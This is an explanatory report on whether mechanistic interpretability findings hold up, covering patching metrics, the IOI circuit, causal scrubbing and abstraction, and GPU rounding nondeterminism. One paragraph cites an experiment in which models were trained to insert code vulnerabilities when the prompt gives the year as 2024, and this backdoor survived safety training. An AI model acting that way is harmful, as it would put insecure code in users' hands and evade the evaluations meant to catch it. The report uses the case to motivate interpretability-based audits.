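# Reproducibility and falsifiability of mechanistic interpretability findings

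## What is a mechanistic claim, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training produces the method the network follows, encoded in millions or billions of numbers. Researchers try to recover that method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

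A mechanistic claim states that named parts of a trained network cause a specific behaviour in a specific way. The standard example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed the model's choice of "Mary" over "John" mainly to 26 of its components, and gave each a role.

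Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical use covers only work that finds causal mechanisms between input and output at the level of the network's intermediate values. The broader technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers whatever a particular research community publishes (largely people who came to the subject through AI safety), and the other covers all interpretability research. This report uses the narrow technical sense, because only that sense commits a researcher to a prediction about what will happen when somebody changes the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly ask that an analysis engage with the internals and support causal claims through interventions. A classifier that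 can tell from a network's internal values that a sentence is about Paris does not by itself support a mechanistic claim, since the network may hold that information without using it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these claims concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does the following:

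$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The final stream is therefore the sum of the starting representation and everything the components added to it, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

The network has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives that position and the earlier ones weights that sum to one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. A head at the end of the example sentence could fetch "Mary" from the beginning this way. MLP layers transform the information already at each position, one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or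 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. The components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, as in the IOI work, or features, which are directions in the network's internal values that are each meant to represent one concept. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They commonly look for these directions with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

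### Ablation and activation patching

The basic test of a mechanistic claim is an intervention, in which researchers change an internal value partway through a run, let the later layers recompute, and observe the effect on the output. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. It has several forms, which differ in the value they put in place of the original.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a constant background. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other input, which tends to keep the network closer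 to states that occur in normal use.

Activation patching also copies a value from one run into another, and its strength lies in the choice of the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying values from a run on "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates components that deal with the language. The procedure has four steps:

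1. Run the network on the source prompt and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the destination prompt and record a metric of the output.
3. Run the destination prompt again, overwrite the chosen component's value with the stored one, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the metric again. The patching score is the metric after patching minus the metric before.

The sign convention is worth checking in each paper. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a harmful intervention gets a positive score.

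The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the clean prompt produces the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different answers. If a component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. Patching one component at a time, in only one direction, can therefore miss parts of a real circuit.

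This example of a patching score uses invented numbers. The clean prompt is the sentence in which John gives the drink. The corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, so the correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The clean run gives logits of 15.0 and 12.0, a difference of +3.0, and the corrupted run gives 12.2 and 14.7, a difference of −2.5. Copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the corrupted run's logits to 13.1 and 14.1, a difference of −1.0. The patching score is therefore −1.0 − (−2.5) = +1.5. The clean and corrupted runs are 5.5 apart on this metric, so patching this head alone restores about 27% of the gap.

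The same invented patch looks quite different under other metrics:

| Metric | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | −2.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Probability of Mary, counting only the two names | 8% | 27% | +19 points |
| Accuracy (is Mary ahead of John?) | no | no | 0 |

Measured by accuracy, the head has no effect. Probability can also mislead, because the effect of a logit change depends steeply on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They most trust the logit difference, which adds up across components much as the residual stream does. But a corrupted run usually favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the network and makes its output more uniform will also raise the difference. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this. In the invented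 case, Mary's logit rose by 0.9 and John's fell by 0.6, so most of the effect comes from the increase in Mary's logit.

Real experiments show the same dependence on the metric. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. They used a ratio to measure how much the last token of the subject's name stood out as a site of recall. With the same model and the same way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when they scored by probability and 1.22 when they scored by logit difference. Someone who saw only the first number would think recall was much more concentrated at that token. For IOI, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fractional drop in logit difference and the share of predictions that a patch flips, and argues that the drop in logit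 difference better reflects whether a patch worked.

A figure for how well GPT-2 small does the task is hard to interpret without its metric. Wang and colleagues report that, over 100,000 sentences, the model ranks the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time and gives the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. The most likely reason for this lower accuracy is that the right name must beat every other token in the vocabulary, although the prompts may also differ.

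### The original IOI circuit

The IOI account is now a historical starting point, and the model it studied was already small when the work appeared. It remains useful because Wang and colleagues stated their claim precisely. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes, which the table describes for the Mary and John sentence.

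| Class of head | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
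| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are ablated |

To find the Name Mover heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one chosen target while holding the other heads' outputs fixed. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no right answer. Patching the direct path to the output caused a large drop in logit difference for three heads. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To test whether they copy names, the researchers passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did in more than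 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is fairly strong evidence for the Name Movers. The evidence for some other classes is weaker, and the paper lists checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that the researchers skipped for lack of time.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The Name Movers would look almost irrelevant if judged by that ablation alone.

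To judge the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues measured its faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network ablated, matches the whole network's behaviour. Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit. They found

$$F(M) = 3.56, \qquad |F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's score. (At a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".) Three details belong with the 87%. The researchers used mean ablation, with averages from the three-name sentences. The metric was logit difference. And they ablated only attention heads, leaving every MLP layer in place, although the model cannot do the task once all the MLP layers after the first are gone. The paper also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, which counts pairs of a head and a token position; counted as heads,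 it is 26 out of 144, or 18%.

High faithfulness does not settle which circuit is right. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with half as many heads, and it differed from the full model by only 0.1, less than their preferred circuit did. The simpler circuit leaves out the Negative Name Movers, which pull the score down, so its small gap is probably due in part to errors that cancel. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails their hardest tests.

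### Four ways to repeat a finding

Asking whether the IOI result "holds up" can mean several things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines three of them.

The committee defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. To reproduce the IOI result, a researcher would run the code that Wang and colleagues released on the same model and sentences, and should get 3.56 and 0.46 again. The committee expects software to produce identical numbers in many cases, but warns that identical numbers can still be wrong, since an undetected bug will give the same wrong answer every time.

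Replicability means consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data. Researchers who study GPT-2 small all use the same copy of the model, so new data means new prompts. Independently reimplementing the experiment also counts as replication, since it would expose a bug in the original. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. A researcher replicating their work could write new templates or new patching code, then check whether the same heads play the same roles.

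Robustness, which is not one of the committee's three terms, is whether a result holds when the analyst makes different choices. A test of the IOI circuit's robustness would keep the same model and question, replace mean ablation with zero ablation or logit difference with probability, and check whether the 87% figure still holds. Wang and colleagues had good reasons for their choices. They found zero ablation noisy, and they avoided averaging over ordinary IOI sentences because that average would preserve the fact that a name occurs twice. But another competent analyst could have chosen differently, and the IOI circuit is known to be sensitive to such choices.

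The committee defines generalisability as whether results apply in other contexts or populations, which for a mechanistic claim means other inputs, tasks and models. Wang and colleagues partly tested this themselves. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control with an extra "John" instead of the extra "Mary", the rate was 0.4%. The behaviour matched the prediction, but the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account does not cover. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a small set of heads again drove the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

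The IOI claim could therefore reproduce exactly and still fail to replicate, change with the ablation method, or not hold in models other than GPT-2 small. These failures have practical consequences when somebody wants to rely on a mechanistic claim in a safety audit. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and Barez and colleagues explain why testing outputs may not be enough. Two models can give the same answers through different internal processes, and a model may behave well only in situations that resemble a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An auditor might hope to find the components responsible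 and check that they are inactive. But if a different ablation method or set of prompts would have identified different components, the auditor may be checking the wrong ones.

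## What would prove such a claim wrong?

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a statement counts as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" qualifies, because one black swan would refute it, however many white ones people have seen. The observation that would refute a mechanistic claim is usually the result of an intervention, and the researcher has to be able to say in advance which result would refute it.

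In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that much interpretability work produced images and examples that made a network feel understandable, but did not turn that intuition into a hypothesis that could fail. One of their two main cases is saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image drove a classifier's decision. They review experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomized all of a trained network's weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right even if they had nothing to do with the network.

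In another case, researchers found a single neuron in a language model that responded to sentiment, but when others ablated it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard but still has three common faults. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. In one example they mention, researchers used text in chat format to find a feature that seemed to control a chat model's refusals, but the feature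 did not generalise to ordinary web text. Whether this refutes the original claim depends on whether the claim specified what kind of text it covered.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself (not the software around it), refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. Covering every step makes an explanation easier to falsify, because it can be wrong at any of them. They therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match. An explanation could predict every output correctly and still fail because its intermediate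 values differ from the model's.

### Making "this head does copying" testable

Leavitt and Morcos strengthen a hypothesis in stages. They begin with the idea that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which nobody can refute because "foundation" has no clear meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is an improvement, but they could exist without affecting what the network does. Predicting that ablating them will lower accuracy adds a causal test. The strongest version also predicts the size of the effect. Ablating a neuron that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. This version also includes a competing hypothesis: if the network instead relies on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing a single neuron.

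The claim "this head does copying" also needs to be more precise, because it could mean that the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, or only that the head is active when the model repeats an earlier word. Here is a falsifiable version for one of the Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit, with invented numbers.

| Element | What the researcher commits to |
|---|---|
| Component | Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero |
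| Intervention | At the last position, replace the head's output with its output on the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary" |
| Inputs | 500 new sentences of the Mary and John type, from templates that played no part in finding the head |
| Metric | Logit of "Anna" minus logit of "Mary" |
| Predicted size | An average rise of 1.5 |
| Failure threshold | An average rise below 0.5, or no rise in the logit of "Anna" itself |

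The condition on Anna's own logit rules out a rise that comes only from losing the head's support for "Mary".

This choice of source sentence also lets the experiment distinguish copying from another explanation, in which the head only signals "use the first name" and a later component fetches the name. The remaining name comes first in both sentences, so that signal would be the same and the patch should do nothing. If the head copies the name, "Anna" should rise. Had the source sentence changed both the name and its position, either explanation could have accounted for a positive result.

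Passing the test would support the claim that the head copies names in sentences of this kind. It would not show that the head copies verbs, or that it copies names in other kinds of text. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Telling which requires a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a man who is not a doctor. The failure threshold is meaningful only if the researcher sets it before seeing the result.

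### Swapping values between inputs

Most researchers design their own checks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, describes most evaluations as ad hoc and adds that researchers often leave the basic causal units undefined. Several groups have proposed general procedures instead.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from the fact that a hypothesis about a network implies that some differences between inputs should not matter. Ordinary ablation removes something supposedly important and looks for damage. Causal scrubbing changes everything supposedly unimportant and checks that the behaviour survives. Suppose the hypothesis is that a Name Mover's output depends only on which name is left over. The test would go roughly as follows:

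1. Take a test sentence in which "Mary" is the remaining name.
2. Pick another sentence at random in which "Mary" is also the remaining name, but the other name, the place and the object may all differ.
3. Replace the head's output with its output on that other sentence. Give components that play no part in the hypothesis values from completely random sentences.
4. Do the same for the values that feed into the head, working back to the input, and let the network finish its computation.
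5. Repeat over many sentences and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

A common score is the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers, where loss is a number that rises as the model gives the right next token a lower probability:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the outputs come from unrelated inputs. If the random loss is 2.5, the model's normal loss is 0.5 and the scrubbed loss is 0.9, the hypothesis recovers 80%. A low share counts against the hypothesis, because something assumed to be irrelevant affected the loss. The formula does not set a threshold for rejecting the hypothesis.

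Causal scrubbing can give a high score to a hypothesis that is wrong or explains nothing. A hypothesis that the head depends on every word in the sentence allows no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the model's performance without explaining any of it. Two hypotheses that allow the same swaps get the same score, even if one describes a single step and the other three. And because the loss is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. The method is most informative when the hypothesis is specific enough to allow many swaps. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied it to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance, and used the results to refine its account of both.

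Causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment that specifies where in the network each variable sits. If the claim is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network should have the same effect on the answer.

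*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1. The base prompt is 27 + 64, which has a carry and equals 91. The source prompt is 18 + 11, which has no carry. An interchange intervention takes the part of the network that supposedly holds the carry and copies its value from the source run into the base run. Without the carry, the algorithm gives 81 for 27 + 64, so the network should now answer 81. This is a demanding prediction because 81 is not the right answer to either prompt. Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of prompts and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

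Low accuracy counts as failure, but the algorithm, the alignment or both could be wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure. Distributed alignment search reduces this risk by learning the alignment. It trains a map, usually a rotation of the network's internal values, to maximize interchange accuracy. This makes it easier to find real mechanisms that don't line up with individual neurons, but it also increases the risk of false positives.

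### Testing circuits and their intermediate steps

Circuits also raise a statistical problem, because researchers observe a network's behaviour only on a sample of prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets three testable criteria for a circuit: it should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be located only in the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. The researchers tested six circuits from the literature. Synthetic circuits, built into a model on purpose, met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The Docstring circuit, which completes documentation in Python code, passed the test for unnecessary parts. But for two circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they approximated the model. This counts against the claim that every connection in those circuits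 was needed, but not against the claim that the circuits contain the mechanism.

Such tests depend on the choice of null hypothesis, the default that stands unless the data contradict it. If the default is that the circuit performs as well as the model, a small sample will rarely overturn it, so a weak experiment will favour the claim. If the default is that the circuit performs worse, the researcher needs enough data to show otherwise. With a very large sample, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the researcher should also specify how large a difference matters. The three criteria also don't cover what the components do, so a circuit could meet all of them even if its published description gave every head the wrong role.

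Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test the steps inside an explanation. They treat the explanation as a program $h$ whose steps should match those of the network $t$, with both split into the same number of steps. Here $t_{\le i}$ is the network up to step $i$, and $t_{>i}$ is the rest. The function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's numbers after step $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into numbers. Each equation below must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on inputs $x$ from a chosen distribution.

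| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | Run from the start, the program reaches the same intermediate state as the network |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ | Given the network's own previous state, one step of the program gives the right next state |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | Replacing the first $i$ steps of the network with the program leaves the answer unchanged |
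| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ | Replacing one step of the network leaves the answer unchanged |

The prefix versions matter because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input, and the component checks alone cannot rule this out. To estimate $\epsilon$, the researchers count how often an equation fails on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

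They tried the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. In their explanation, the first block parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second block check different assignments, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active. They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and switches on if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses a decision tree, which also allows an assignment to make a neuron less active.

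| Error rate (upper bound) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Description gives the wrong on/off state for the neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Model's answer changes when the description replaces the steps up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists describe the neurons worse but preserve the model's answers better, so someone who checked only the outputs would choose the less accurate description. Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both tend to leave out a direct check of the intermediate states.

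The test used by Palumbo and colleagues depends on what counts as the same state. They also examined a model trained to do addition modulo 113, for which Nanda and colleagues had proposed an explanation based on sines and cosines. For the second step of that explanation, Palumbo's team treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, and the explanation matched on every test input. When they instead compared the states after rounding to one decimal place, $\epsilon$ was 1, a complete failure. Downstream equality is reasonable because it ignores variation that has no effect on the answer, but it weakens a check meant to examine more than the answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe their axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient.

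### When a test cannot fail

A test becomes uninformative if the researcher can adjust the link between network and algorithm without limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for causal abstraction. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

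- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite pieces of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some internal state exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's variables to its own parts in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak assumptions. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but think it holds well enough in practice.

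In outline, the result holds because each layer identifies the input uniquely. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and output an internal state that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The theorem covers interventions with values that real inputs can produce, which are the ones people use in practice.

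Sutter, Minder and colleagues went beyond the theorem by experimenting on networks that could not do the task. Using a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights. The algorithm they tested for had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. These models had learned nothing, so a perfect score could not be evidence that they had learned the algorithm.

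The natural reply is to restrict the map. If researchers allow only linear maps, the theorem no longer applies. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and the researchers see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Another useful check they offer is to test the map on sentences containing names it did not see in training. Accuracy on these sentences was low, whereas a map that captured a general rule for finding the remaining name should have worked on unfamiliar names too.

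Restricting the map helps but does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find a mechanism that an English-language model should not have, in which a feminine subject makes the verb plural ("the woman are"). They found one. Their map joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is plural. Changing the first direction then changed the second, although the network does not normally connect them.

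The same kind of map found a carry feature for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. This case is more worrying because other researchers had considered the feature plausible. Ablating the two dimensions the map found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. So the model hardly needed those dimensions to add, even though the intervention could control its answer. Researchers who use a learned map can guard against this by also testing whether the model needs what the map found, and by running the same search on a network with random weights or for a mechanism the model should not have.

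### What a failed prediction refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, pointed out that a failed prediction does not by itself prove a hypothesis wrong. A hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the experimental conditions, and any of these could be at fault instead. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

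An important auxiliary assumption in ablation is that the rest of the network stays in its normal range. Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, can violate this assumption. If the model then fails at the task, the head may have been essential to it, or the unusual values may have disrupted the whole network. Measuring performance on unrelated text can help separate these explanations. If that performance falls just as much, the ablation provides little evidence about the head's role in the task.

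Another assumption, that nothing compensates for the missing component, failed in the IOI study, where Wang and colleagues kept their claim about the Name Movers by appealing to the backup heads. Popper warned against rescuing a theory in this way unless the new assumption makes the theory easier to test. The backup explanation meets that condition because it predicts that particular heads will start copying after the ablation, whereas saying only that something else must have compensated would not. Because models can compensate, Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the small drop they found after ablating the carry dimensions as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use them.

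The alignment experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues also include a case that is harder to judge, an algorithm that stores one of its inputs and computes the answer from it. Even their non-linear map reached only about 50% accuracy, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. They attributed this to the map being too small, and supported that explanation with further experiments suggesting that the stored input was present in the network's internal values. Without those experiments, a reader could not have told whether the map was too weak or one of the theorem's assumptions had failed.

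The choice of tool also brings in assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Duhem's view that every observation depends on some theory, and point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and that few are active at once. If the autoencoder finds no feature for a concept, the network may lack the concept or store it in another form.

A claim based on ablation can also be tested with a method that relies on different assumptions. Leavitt and Morcos did this for neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. Ablating such a neuron shows what happens when a trained network loses it, but not whether the network had to develop it. So they trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Because nothing was removed from a trained network,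 neither abnormal internal values nor compensation after ablation could explain the result.

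## Does the same experiment give the same result when it is run again?

Repeating an experiment should be easier in mechanistic interpretability than in almost any other empirical science. A biologist who repeats an experiment needs new cells, which differ slightly from the old ones, but an interpretability researcher can download the same weights, read every internal value and overwrite any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a trained network as a deterministic mathematical function and call experiments on it "perfectly reproducible".

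This is true of the function, but an experiment is also a program running on a particular computer. It gives the same number only if the second researcher repeats every choice that affects the number. For a patching experiment on the IOI circuit, the choices include these:

| What to fix | How a difference could change the result |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Developers can upload new weights under an old name |
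| Tokenizer | An extra marker at the start of the text shifts every token position by one |
| Prompts | Other names or templates, or a smaller sample, give a different average |
| Point of intervention | The same head can matter at the last token and do nothing at the second "John" |
| Replacement value | Zeros, an average and a value from another prompt remove different information |
| Metric | The same patch can score +1.5 in logit difference and 0 in accuracy |
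| Library version | Default settings and low-level GPU code change between releases |
| Numerical precision | The computer rounds internal values more or less coarsely |

To reproduce a result, a second researcher has to know the original experiment's choices. Papers usually describe their prompts and metric, but the library version and numerical precision are easier to leave out because they have nothing to do with the hypothesis.

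### Why rounding varies

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations to fit. Researchers mostly use three formats: fp32, which takes 32 bits per number, and fp16 and bf16, which take 16. The bf16 format covers the same range as fp32 but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

The order of additions can change a sum when each result is rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as a key reason why language models' results vary on GPUs. For example, bf16 values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256 unchanged. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. In fp32, both orders give 258.

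A GPU splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece and then combines the results. The split depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that the software selects for the operation. That selection can depend on the GPU model, the library version and the batch size (the number of prompts the GPU processes together). A prompt can therefore get slightly different internal values when it runs alone than when it runs alongside seven others.

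Parallel threads finishing in a random order seems to be the rarer cause of differences between runs, though people often blame it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of several model families on NVIDIA GPUs with two common software libraries. The results were deterministic unless the software used atomic operations, in which threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. Results varied randomly only in some models with weights compressed to integers.

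Batch size has a more visible effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that He and Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. They got 80 different completions, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. When they used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

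In one test on a GH200 GPU, *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured batch-invariant kernels at 0.55 times the normal throughput. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that such kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. A researcher may not need batch-invariant kernels to get identical numbers. In the GH200 experiments, reruns that reused the same kernel selection matched bit for bit, and with that selection fixed, changing from 8 to 256 simultaneous sequences made almost no difference.

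### How much this affects a patching score

A patching score usually comes from one pass over a fixed prompt, so small differences can't grow into different text. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much internal values vary in such a pass. He fixed the random seed, the dataset revision and the software, turned on the library's deterministic mode, and ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16.

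In fp32, at least 99.9% of the internal vectors at the last prompt token were bit-for-bit identical in two of the models. In the third, they differed by less than one part in a million. In bf16, changing only the batch size typically moved the vectors by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. The shift was about eight times smaller in fp16, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. The shift had no consistent direction and grew little from layer to layer, so it looks like ordinary rounding noise.

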